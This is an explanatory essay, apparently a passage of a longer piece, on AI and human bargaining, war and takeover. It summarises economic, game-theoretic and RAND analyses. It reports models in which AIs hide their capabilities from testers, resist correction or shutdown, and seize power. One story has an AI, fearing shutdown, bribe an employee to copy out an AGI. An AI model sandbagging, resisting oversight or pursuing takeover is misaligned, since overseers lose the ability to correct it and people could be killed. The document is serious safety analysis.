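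Wages in the second column stay high for longer because people have more machines to work alongside. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, calls this a race between automation, which lowers wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them. If automation is too fast, wages may fall even if machines never learn to do every task. Once machines can do every task, adding more of them no longer helps workers.

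Restrepo's model caps wages at the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. He bases his optimism about average wages on a thought experiment in which workers set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before AGI. If wages outside the zone were lower, people would gain by moving into it.

The zone would need land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that his argument breaks down if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources like these. The zone is much like people's disagreement point in Mohseni's model, which is what they would have if they reached no agreement. People can fall back on their old way of life only if they can still afford the land.

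Restrepo's paper is called *We Won't be Missed* because, he says, the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but an AGI economy would barely be affected. In Mohseni's terms, θ would be close to 1.

Physical work might keep θ lower. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, often take much more computing power than mathematics. If essential physical work is expensive enough to automate, people could go on doing it for a long time, or permanently if computing power stops growing. Labour would then keep a share of income, though each worker's pay would still depend on how many others wanted the same job.

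### Smith's case for continued jobs

Noah Smith made the best-known optimistic argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but points out that computing power will always be limited. In his example, an AI using a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor produces $200 worth of care. The AI should still do the engineering and leave the medical care to the doctor, because it would lose $1,000 an hour by switching.

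Restrepo's limit on wages applies here too. The human doctor does a fifth as much medical work as the AI, whose computing power could earn $2,000 in engineering. If patients became willing to pay the human more than $400, they would pay an AI doctor more than $2,000, and some computing power would move from engineering into medicine. The doctor's pay can therefore keep rising only if the value of computing power does. Smith expects that value to rise without limit as society gets richer. In Restrepo's model, it eventually settles at a fixed level as computing power becomes plentiful, and wages stop growing with the economy.

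Restrepo has the better argument on this point. As more computing power goes into engineering, extra engineering becomes less valuable than extra medicine, so AI has a reason to do both. But this could take a long time, and Smith may be right about the years when computing power is still scarce.

Smith's exception for energy is more serious. Comparative advantage protects people only if AI's growth is limited by something they don't need, such as chips, rather than by energy. Smith thinks chips are the more likely limit, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

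When he republished the essay in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger is that AI will take too much land and energy, and he suggested laws to limit data centres. This brings him closer to Mohseni than his title suggests, because people with jobs can still lose out if they can't afford what they need.

### The comparison with horses

Horses show what can happen when a partner becomes unnecessary. They were still relatively good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived. According to Smith, they were doomed because they needed stables on expensive city land and people to look after them, and both had become more valuable elsewhere. Food wasn't the cause, since it was getting cheaper. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules. Similarly, a commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that the resources that keep a person alive could be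 used to run more AI.

Biology has similar cases. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy and have lived inside them for well over a billion years. Mohseni mentions *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do the job it still needed them for. Domestic animals have survived in huge numbers, but their owners control their breeding and how they live, which would be domination if it happened to people.

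People are in a much stronger position than horses were when cars replaced them, because people own nearly everything, write the laws and can organise against a threat they see coming. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how the transition would begin, though it could be a better guide to the outcome if people lost those advantages along the way.

### What the labour share shows in 2026

Labour's share of US output has fallen to a record low. It was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 62 to 65 per cent for most of the time between the Second World War and about 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (2026). On another measure, in Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP*, wages and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be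 the first year below half since 1929.

AI may have contributed to the fall in labor's share of income, but nobody has shown that it caused most of it. *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (Garga and Olivei, Boston Fed, 2026) finds that technology played some role after the pandemic. It finds less evidence that companies simply gained more market power, though new technology may have helped some of them do so.

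The economist Brent Neiman, in *Why Labor's Share of Wealth Is Shrinking*, calls technology probably the most important cause of the decline in labour's share. He and his colleagues found that the share had fallen in countries with strong unions as well as those with weak ones, and had generally fallen most where computing equipment had become cheapest.

Much of that technology is older than today's AI, and productivity growth picked up mostly before generative AI. Accounting also affects labor's share. According to Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income covers the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Computers wear out quickly, so heavy investment in them raises that cost and leaves a smaller share for everyone else. Pay can rise even when labor's share falls. Hourly compensation rose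 3.7 per cent over the year, although prices rose faster.

These figures measure how people divide income, whereas θ measures what AI could produce alone, so even if AI had caused the whole decline, they wouldn't show that it needs people less. If every American worker stayed at home, output would fall by much more than half. AI's independence is still close to zero, because people run the mines, chip factories and power grids it depends on. The falling labour share fits Mohseni's result about bargaining power better, since it shows that people can be indispensable and still get a shrinking part of what they help to produce.

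### If people become cheap to keep

Economic growth could make human needs a tiny part of the economy, which in Mohseni's model greatly reduces how much an AI has to care about people. Suppose κ rises from 1 to 100 while *x*, the share people need, falls from a tenth to a thousandth. κ*x* is still 0.1, so the lower bound on care stays at 0.14, whereas it would rise to 0.94 if the share stayed at a tenth. With growth like this, a slightly kind AI might be enough.

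Mohseni accepts this but doubts that human needs can shrink indefinitely. A person needs roughly 100 watts of energy from food, however advanced farming becomes. For eight billion people that is nearly a terawatt, or about five millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Farming uses far more than this because crops waste most of the light that falls on them. An AI with an insatiable goal and no care for people would gain by taking even this small minimum.

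### If AI has no reason to harm people

An AI that can get everything it wants elsewhere might leave people with what they have. Mohseni agrees that they would then be no worse off than before AI. The end of mutualism becomes a disaster if the AI wants the same land, energy or materials as people, which it can take without violence by outbidding them. The model doesn't determine how much people would lose this way, but Mohseni assumes that the loss grows with the AI's capability.

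Barnett argues in the discussion of his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less useful. He compares them to today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of anyone's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments, people who disagreed with them would have a reason to fight them.

Hunter-gatherers are an awkward example, because farmers and states took most of the land they once used. Barnett considers a similar problem with wild animals, which people kill by clearing forests even without any hostility toward them. He expects AI to treat people better than that, partly because people can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities. AIs might also adopt a rule against harming weaker agents, since each of them could one day be weaker than its successors. Many people similarly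 support decent treatment of the elderly because they expect to grow old themselves.

A critic in the same discussion replies that such rules work among people because nearly everybody wants to fit in and disapproves of rule-breakers. A society in which almost nobody cared about the rules for their own sake would need far stronger enforcement, and the enforcers would be just as untrustworthy. An AI that makes more paperclips when it can own property might make still more if it could also break the law without getting caught. The objection seems right for AIs that care only about their own goals, but it isn't clear that AIs trained on human behaviour will be like that.

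Mohseni partly agrees with Barnett. An AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm people who only want to consume, because they are cheap to satisfy. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI with a goal of its own has a reason to resist that. If people value control enough that no amount of consumption could make up for losing it, then an AI with nearly all the bargaining power needs care of at least

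α = ρ*g* / (ρ*g* + *c*)

Here *g* is how well the AI's goal is doing, on a scale from 0 to 1, *c* is how much weight people put on control, and ρ is how likely they are to use full control to correct the AI. With *g* at 1 and *c* at 0.5, an AI needs an α of 0.17 if people would correct it 10 per cent of the time, and 0.64 if they would correct it 90 per cent of the time. So an AI has to care more to accept effective oversight than to accept weak oversight. This limit doesn't rise with κ, so it is much less demanding than the one for insatiable goals, but it applies even to an AI that is willing to leave people rich.

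### If the law still protects people

People who produce nothing can live well today if they own property and the law protects it. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, thinks people could live on retirement income from their property after AI has overtaken them. AI would need to accept the same laws as people, but it wouldn't need to share their values.

If AI remains a tool, whoever controls it becomes the other party in Mohseni's model, and α measures how much those people care about everybody else. If AIs act for themselves, Barnett and others propose giving them property and the right to make contracts, which may encourage them to trade. But a selfish AI will keep to the arrangement only while it benefits, and the gains from trading with people shrink as θ approaches 1. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also favour such rights, but they leave out of their argument the most capable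 AIs, which may need nothing from people.

Laws can also work by penalizing those who break them. In the model, this is a positive γ, which lasts only while the penalty is large compared with what the AI could gain. Somebody also has to impose the penalty. If AIs run the courts and the police, people's pensions depend on whether those AIs care about people or have some other built-in reason to enforce the law.

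The law can still be useful, because the people who write it today also control the courts, the police and the electricity. They can require that humans enforce it, and they can test whether AI judges and police uphold it when doing so is against their own interests. These measures would be much harder to introduce after people had lost that control.

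## Why AI and people might fight when both would gain from a deal

As long as an AI needs people, or people can still damage it, both sides lose something by fighting. Most disputes between people end without violence for the same reason. Political scientists have a standard model of why wars still happen, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to AI.

### The bargaining model of war

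The model comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which begins with the puzzle of why wars happen at all. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have done better to agree on the war's outcome beforehand and skip the fighting. Saying that one side expected to gain from war doesn't fully explain it, because that leaves open why that side couldn't get the same gain from a deal, without the losses of fighting.

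Suppose an AI and humanity disagree about who should control the world's energy and computing power. Call the whole stake 1, and suppose that the winner of a war would take all of it. The AI would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the AI *a* and people *b*. War is then worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *b* to people, so both prefer any split that gives the AI a share between

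*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

If the AI's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.7 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.2 to people, and the fighting destroys the remaining 0.2. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8, even though the AI would probably win a war. Such a deal may not be good for people, because it only has to be better for them than war, which is their disagreement point here.

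Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble. An AI whose goal was worthless without the entire stake would break this assumption, because it would prefer a 70 per cent chance of everything to a guaranteed 80 per cent share. He also assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Even two claimants to a single throne could take turns or draw lots. The loser would have to accept the result, though, and Powell (2006) argues that cases like this are really commitment problems, in which the sides can't rely on each other to keep an agreement. That leaves two explanations for war between rational opponents. Either they misjudge each other and can't clear it up by talking, or they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

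### Disagreeing about who would win

Suppose a war would cost each side 0.1 of the stake. The AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7, but people put the AI's chance at 0.4. The AI won't accept less than 0.6 of the stake, and people won't offer more than 0.5, so there is no deal. With these costs, no deal is possible whenever the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds people's estimate by more than 0.2, the total cost of the war.

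Similarly, in 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It couldn't persuade the Russians by telling them this, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined the plan. Fearon thinks the incentive to bluff or keep secrets is the important part of the explanation, because opponents could otherwise settle an honest disagreement by sharing what they know.

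Goldstein expects such misjudgements to be unusually likely between people and AI. Researchers measure AI with tests, but a score on a multiple-choice exam doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought a war against AI before, and some weapons that harm people, such as biological weapons, may do nothing to software. People also can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings, and AI systems often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

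All this makes the outcome hard to predict, but both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds reasons why they would disagree. An AI may weigh evidence differently from people, both sides may bluff, and people who see AI as just a tool may be certain they would win. Human overconfidence seems the most plausible of these reasons, since it requires nothing unusual of the AI.

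People can copy an AI opponent and watch it in thousands of simulated situations, which no general has been able to do with an enemy. This should narrow the disagreement, unless the AI recognises the simulations and behaves differently in them.

### Promises that neither side can rely on

War can also break out when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose everybody expects the AI's chance of winning to rise from 0.7 to 0.95. War will then be worth 0.85 to the AI after its losses, so people can expect at most 0.15 of the stake in a peaceful deal. If they fight now, they can expect 0.2 after theirs. Both sides would do better than fighting now if the AI promised to leave people 0.3 forever and kept its promise. But once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise, and people know this. In Fearon's version of this argument, the side that is losing ground fights to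 avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

The AI could try to make up for this by letting people have the whole stake until the balance shifts. Let *w* be the fraction of the stake's total value, over all future years, that falls before the shift. The most that peace can then offer people is

*w* + 0.15(1 − *w*)

This is more than 0.2 if *w* is above about 6 per cent. If the AI would later have all the bargaining power, people would get nothing after the shift, and *w* would have to be above 20 per cent. So whether peace is possible depends heavily on how quickly the AI gains strength and how much people care about the distant future. Suppose the shift is five years away. If people value each year 5 per cent less than the one before, those five years hold about 23 per cent of the total value, and peace is possible in both cases. If they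 value each year only 1 per cent less, the five years hold about 5 per cent, and people do better by fighting.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large and fast shift in power. AI improves steadily as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can help improve AI. He compares the danger to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could build a weapon. The AI might also expect people to attack it for this reason and strike first.

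Goldstein thinks disputes about power itself would be especially hard to settle, because a concession would weaken whichever side made it in every later dispute. For example, an AI might agree to have an off-switch, or people might let it improve itself a little. He suggests limiting how fast AI's abilities grow.

An advantage to whoever attacks first can also rule out a deal. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.8 if it struck first, but only 0.55 if people did. With the same costs as before, the AI needs at least 0.7 of the stake not to attack, and people need at least 0.35. These add up to more than 1, so no split can keep both sides from attacking. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself, because countries have lived in peace for years with weapons that favoured the attacker. It may matter more if an AI could spread beyond anybody's reach within hours, but people could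 stop it by cutting the power first.

Even after a war had begun, both sides might prefer to limit it. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that enemies often settle on obvious limits without discussing them, such as stopping at a coastline or not using gas. These limits tend to work because each side has something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the AI sparing theirs, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein's proposals include giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, which would at least create a border.

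These arguments show that the usual obstacles to a deal could be large, but not that war would follow. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a coin came up heads. The model also treats humanity as a single decision-maker. In practice, the companies best placed to stop an AI early profit from making it stronger, so people may be less likely to start a preventive war than the model implies.

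### Halting a change that would help both sides

Instead of going to war, people could stop an AI from growing stronger by refusing to build the next version. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. In the first, people and the AI share resources under an agreement. People can then either halt, which keeps that agreement in place, or let the AI become more capable and independent and renegotiate from a weaker position. They halt if they expect the new agreement to be worse for them than the old one.

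This can waste a large gain. In one of Mohseni's examples, the AI at first cares enough about people to leave them all the resources. It could become 50 times more capable, while the resources people hold become more than three times as productive. People could then give up 70 per cent of the resources and live as well as before, so both sides would prefer any split that gave people a little more than 30 per cent. But if the AI will be strong enough to insist on giving people less than that, they halt its development.

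Making the AI care more about people doesn't reliably solve this. Mohseni tried 1,681 combinations of how independent the AI would become and how much bargaining power it would have. The weight in the table is how much the AI values human welfare, from 0 to 1.

| Weight on human welfare | Combinations in which people halt wastefully |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

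A moderately caring AI makes things worse because the good deal it gives people in the first period leaves them with more to lose. The percentages depend on the numbers in the example, but the pattern suggests that people could have good reason to stop an AI that treats them well.

If the AI could bind itself in advance to a particular split, people would halt only when there was nothing to gain from continuing. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that an AGI might visibly rewrite its own goals. This could bind it, but only if people could read the new goals and be sure that the AGI wouldn't change them back. Mohseni points out that any such commitment has to bind an AI that may later outwit whoever enforces it. It is therefore most likely to work if people set it up while they can still refuse to continue.

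### Why even a well-meaning AI might hide its abilities

To halt at the right time, people have to know how capable the AI is. But if they halt every AI that looks too capable, a capable AI has a reason to look weak. In Mohseni's model, it hides its abilities if the cost of hiding is less than

(1 − *η*)*V*

where *V* is how much the AI values being allowed to continue and *η* is the chance that testers see through the deception. If *V* is 10 and testers catch 30 per cent of such attempts, an AI will hide whenever hiding costs it less than 7.

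An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide its capabilities as a misaligned one, because it also values the good it could do if people let it continue. In the model, all highly capable AIs therefore hide their capabilities, and catching one doing so is no evidence that it is misaligned. This holds only while capable AIs are rare enough for people to keep trusting low scores. Suppose people gain 1 by letting a weak AI continue, lose 4 on average by letting a capable one continue, and catch 30 per cent of deceptions. Low scores are then worth trusting only if no more than about 26 per cent of AIs are highly capable.

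Mohseni notes that researchers have got language models to do badly on purpose in ability tests. This shows that language models can hide their abilities, but not that they would choose to. Mohseni's model also leaves out the possibility that an AI values honesty for its own sake. An AI that strongly disliked deceiving people might show its abilities even if it expected people to stop it. If developers could train aligned AIs to be like that, concealment would become a warning sign again. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

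### Letting AIs own property

The war Goldstein describes and the wasteful halt Mohseni describes both happen because one side can't rely on the other's promises. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes to reduce this problem by giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights.

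Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by only 40 per cent, a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent is worth much more, so the company wants to shut the AI down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this. It can also foresee that the police and the government would take the company's side, which gives it a reason to disable people in general. Salib and Goldstein count a shutdown as an attack by people, and describe the situation with these payoffs, the AI's first:

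| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real order could be different, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

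Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted helps only with some payoffs. Suppose this right guarantees 1,500 to an AI that works obediently for people, leaving them 3,500. The AI then prefers to obey, and people prefer this to leaving it alone. But if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is less to share. To stop the AI from attacking, people would have to give it more than 1,000, which would leave them with less than 3,000. They would do better to leave the AI alone, but then it would attack.

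Trade can raise both sides' payoff from peace. An AI could sell a cancer treatment for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. It couldn't enforce a contract that only promised peace, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Suppose such trades add 300 a year to each side's payoff from peace, and each side values each year's gain at 90 per cent of the previous year's. The trades are then worth 3,000 in total to each side, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

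In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack. Each side has to believe that the other prefers peace, and the information problems remain.

Fearon describes a harder case, two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Ordinary traders can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him again, but a dead gunslinger can't punish anyone, so meeting repeatedly doesn't make the two any safer. An AI that trades with people has somewhat more reason to keep the peace, because destroying them would also cost it its customers and suppliers. This protects people less as the trade becomes less valuable. If the AI's gain fell to 100 a year, peace would be worth 4,000 to it, and a surprise attack would again be worth more.

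Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore excludes the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They expect this group to be small for a long time, because comparative advantage could keep people useful even to some superintelligent AIs. But people stay useful only while their work is worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use, so the proposal stops working at about the point where people most need protection.

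AI companies would also have reason to resist the proposal. They spend huge sums on training because they expect to keep what the AI earns, and the proposal would let the AI keep some of it. A government could later take the AI's property, just as it could repeal a ban on deleting AIs. But people would then lose their own gains from trading with the AI, so they have a better reason to respect its property than a ban that only costs them money.

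For the question of who ends up with the world's resources, the most serious objection to giving AIs property rights is that it would help them get rich. An AI with these rights could save and reinvest its earnings openly, while an escaped AI has to do so in secret. Salib and Goldstein reply that wherever the rights make any difference, their expected effect is good, because they give AIs such a strong reason to keep the peace. They add that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law could fine it for fraud or violence, or for trying to gain too much power.

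The second reply is stronger, but it holds only while people can collect the fine. Goldstein's own account of war also counts against the proposal, because he considers deals that make one side stronger the hardest to keep. If trade would raise the AI's chance of winning a later war from 0.7 to 0.95, people who foresee this have a reason to stop trading or to attack.

A law could try to prevent this by limiting how many chips, robots or power stations an AI may own. The limit would have to be tight enough to keep the AI from becoming too strong, but loose enough that peace is still worth more to it than war. In the example, peace is worth more only if the AI gains more than 200 a year from trade. A limit that halved its gains from 300 to 150 would reduce the value of peace to 4,500, and the AI would again do better to attack.

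## When control of resources ends in mass death

Ruling people and killing them have different causes. A ruler who depends on people's work wants them alive, and one who has no use for them might still leave them alone. Huge numbers of people could also die without any AI ruling them, for example if governments fought a war with AI weapons.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies omnicides, meaning events that kill all or almost all people, by who, if anyone, intends to kill. The killing could be unintended, or it could be intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals or an AI. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intended even if the killers meant to kill only a smaller group.

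An invented story illustrates each case. In the unintended case, robots gain legal rights, come to do most of the world's work and buying, and outnumber human voters. Land then earns more under solar panels than under crops, so farming shrinks until most people starve. In the story about states, governments give fleets of drones standing orders to hit back whenever an enemy crosses a line, and each response sets off a bigger one. In the story about institutions, robotics companies go to war with their own governments. When a government attacks one company, another releases a disease and hopes to bargain with the vaccine. In the story about individuals, small groups who want humanity gone rehearse their attack with AI in simulated worlds.

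The last story is the only one in which an AI itself intends to kill people. AGIs run companies from closed facilities and hire people to carry out their instructions, because society won't let AGIs act freely in public. A social media AI that fears being switched off bribes and frightens an employee into handing over a copy of one of these AGIs. The two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, then win the war that follows with help from people who side with them. The survivors live pleasantly under their rule while the AGIs quietly build enough robots to run the economy without people. The AGIs then use the living world, including the survivors, as fuel and building material.

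Critch and Tsimerman offer these stories as dangers to avoid and don't say how likely they are. In three of the five, people do the killing with AI that mostly does what they tell it, so making AI obedient wouldn't prevent those deaths. In the last story, domination turns into extermination only when machines can replace human workers.

### What an AI would gain by killing people

*The Problem*, from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gives three reasons why a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would wipe people out. It would want to eliminate them as competitors and take the resources they live on, and its industry would ruin the planet as a side effect.

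People might be a threat even to an AI that could easily beat them, because they could build a second superintelligence with other goals. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that killing people looks easier than watching them forever. One reader replied that an AI could run several superintelligent guards for every human, since this would take few resources compared with feeding the human. That seems right for an AI that already controls everything, but an AI might not have the guards yet in the first weeks after a takeover.

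The argument about resources mostly comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an AI takes resources whenever doing so gains it more than it uses up. Soares adds that the AI could kill people without touching them, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors.

Ordinary industry might do the damage much sooner. MIRI thinks self-copying machines could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through their waste and heat. A rough calculation shows how fast they would have to grow. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. If machines released another 12,000 terawatts, for example from fusion, the planet would have to warm by about 6°C to shed the heat, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour would add to that. Those 12,000 terawatts are 600 times what people use now, or a little over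 nine doublings, which would take about nine months at one doubling a month and about nine years at one a year. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt adds that killing people might help an AI win. A weaker AI might have to threaten people or kill many of them to be reasonably sure of success, while a very powerful one could take over without much bloodshed. Failed attempts could also kill many people. But an AI that needs human allies for a while has a reason to kill fewer.

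Greenblatt also considers an AI that wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it would amount to killing them. Training data contains so much about humans that an AI might develop odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific than the condition of the people alive today.

### Who would keep the power on

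An AI that took over tomorrow would need people to keep it running. Power stations need crews and fuel, chips wear out, and the factories that make new ones depend on thousands of suppliers. If the AI killed the people who do this work before machines could replace them, it would soon shut down for lack of power or working chips.

The growth model in Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, shows how sharp the change is when machines can do everything. Output depends on hardware and on the thinking that directs it. While some of that thinking still requires people, output is roughly

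*Y* = *F*(α*K*, γ*AhN*)

where *K* is machines and computers, *A* is technology, *h* is people's skill, *N* is the number of people, and α and γ are constants. Each input is useless without the other, so if *N* falls to zero, output does too, however many machines there are. After full automation, it becomes

*Y* = *F*(α*K*, *A*(*hN* + ψχ*K*))

Here χ*K* is computing power and ψ is how efficiently software uses it. The AI's thinking now adds to people's thinking and can replace it. Killing everybody removes only the human part, *hN*, which by then is a tiny part of the total.

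Growiec and Prettner leave human physical work out of these equations, but without people, an AI that had no robots would probably run short of physical work first. Suppose an AI needs the work of 10 million people to run its mines, power stations and factories, and has 10,000 robots that can each replace one person. The number of robots would have to double ten times, which would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month. People would be building the robots for much of that time, and they could stop.

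People might also build the whole robot workforce for their own purposes. RAND has warned policymakers of a possible future in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. An AI that took over such a workforce could skip most of the doublings.

The need for workers also protects only the workers. An AI that needed 10 million people could let the other eight billion die, as long as the 10 million kept working for it. Even the workers would be safe only if the AI cared about its own survival and judged correctly when it could do without them. An AI that was losing a war against another AI might risk killing them too early. Nor would the need for workers stop human killers like those in Critch and Tsimerman's stories, who don't need their AI to outlive them.

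### Whether it could kill everybody

In 2025 three researchers at RAND studied whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove the hypothesis.

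Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. An AI could plausibly use disease to kill everyone, but it would be very difficult. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, but the team concluded that greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could leave people nowhere to live.

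The team judged that the AI would need four things, and would fail without any one of them:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people

The last condition is needed because the AI would still have work to do after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks meeting all four conditions would be immensely hard, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI that met them, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

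This is the most careful study of the question so far, and it is good evidence that extinction is difficult. It is much weaker evidence that mass destruction is difficult, because a disease could kill about eight billion people and still leave 800,000 alive.

Vermeer also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but the team studied only three threats, and these didn't include an AI economy that overheats the planet while making something else. A participant in the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI already in control would be in no hurry. It could take centuries to cause extinction and order people to help. The RAND team's conditions are hardest to meet for an AI that has to hide from governments, which wouldn't be necessary for an AI that had replaced them.

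### Why it might not bother

An AI might give up very little by sparing people. In a reply to Soares's essay, Paul Christiano estimated that killing everybody would increase an AI's resources by something like one part in a billion, or even a trillion. The main drawback of keeping people alive is that the AI would have to build more slowly to avoid wrecking the Earth, which Christiano guesses would delay it by about a month. An AI that plans to settle other galaxies over billions of years would lose only the few galaxies that the expansion of the universe carried out of its reach during that month.

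Greenblatt gives similar figures and puts the delay at probably under a month and very likely under a year. Keeping the whole Earth in good condition would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take the least, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI could therefore spare people and still destroy everything around them.

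A tiny amount of care might be enough if people need only a tiny share of resources. Mohseni's formula gives a lower bound on how much an AI must care. For an AI with a capability of 1,000, the bound falls from 0.99 when people need a tenth of all resources to about 0.000002 when they need a billionth.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would happily spend that much on things like protecting animals they will never see, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they doubt exist. An AI with equally messy preferences might spend as much on the species that created it.

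An AGI might also preserve living humans, or stored copies of human minds, to sell to any aliens it met who cared about such things. Greenblatt thinks that even if most powerful beings had better uses for their resources, a few who cared could be enough. Soares accepts that a sale to aliens is plausible. Nobody has any evidence about what aliens would pay for, so this is a weak reason to expect an AGI to preserve us.

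All of this assumes a patient AI with no serious competitors. Suppose instead that two AIs own equal numbers of factories and each can double its number every month. If one stops building for a month to protect people, its share of the factories falls from a half to a third. It loses a third of its share, whereas a lone ruler would lose only a billionth of its resources from the same delay. Christiano thinks such conflict between AIs is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an economics paper, also warns that fighting between superintelligent AIs could make the Earth uninhabitable.

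Soares doubts that such fights would last long, because he expects one AI to get far ahead quickly. Such a lead would remove Christiano's main reason to expect mass death, but it would also leave people entirely dependent on what that AI cared about.

Greenblatt describes two other ways in which an AI that cares slightly about humans could still fail to spare them. An impatient AI might refuse even a month's delay, though it would also have less reason to take over. Or an AI might care a little but never act on it, as people and companies often neglect very low priorities even when they would take few resources.

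### Caring in the wrong way

In a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would only have to care about people "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. But he thinks making an AI care a little is as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11.

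"Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how an AI's slight care for humans could go wrong. An AI that spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity the first time someone wished for it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences would also interfere. Just as humans who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that liked humans might still alter them.

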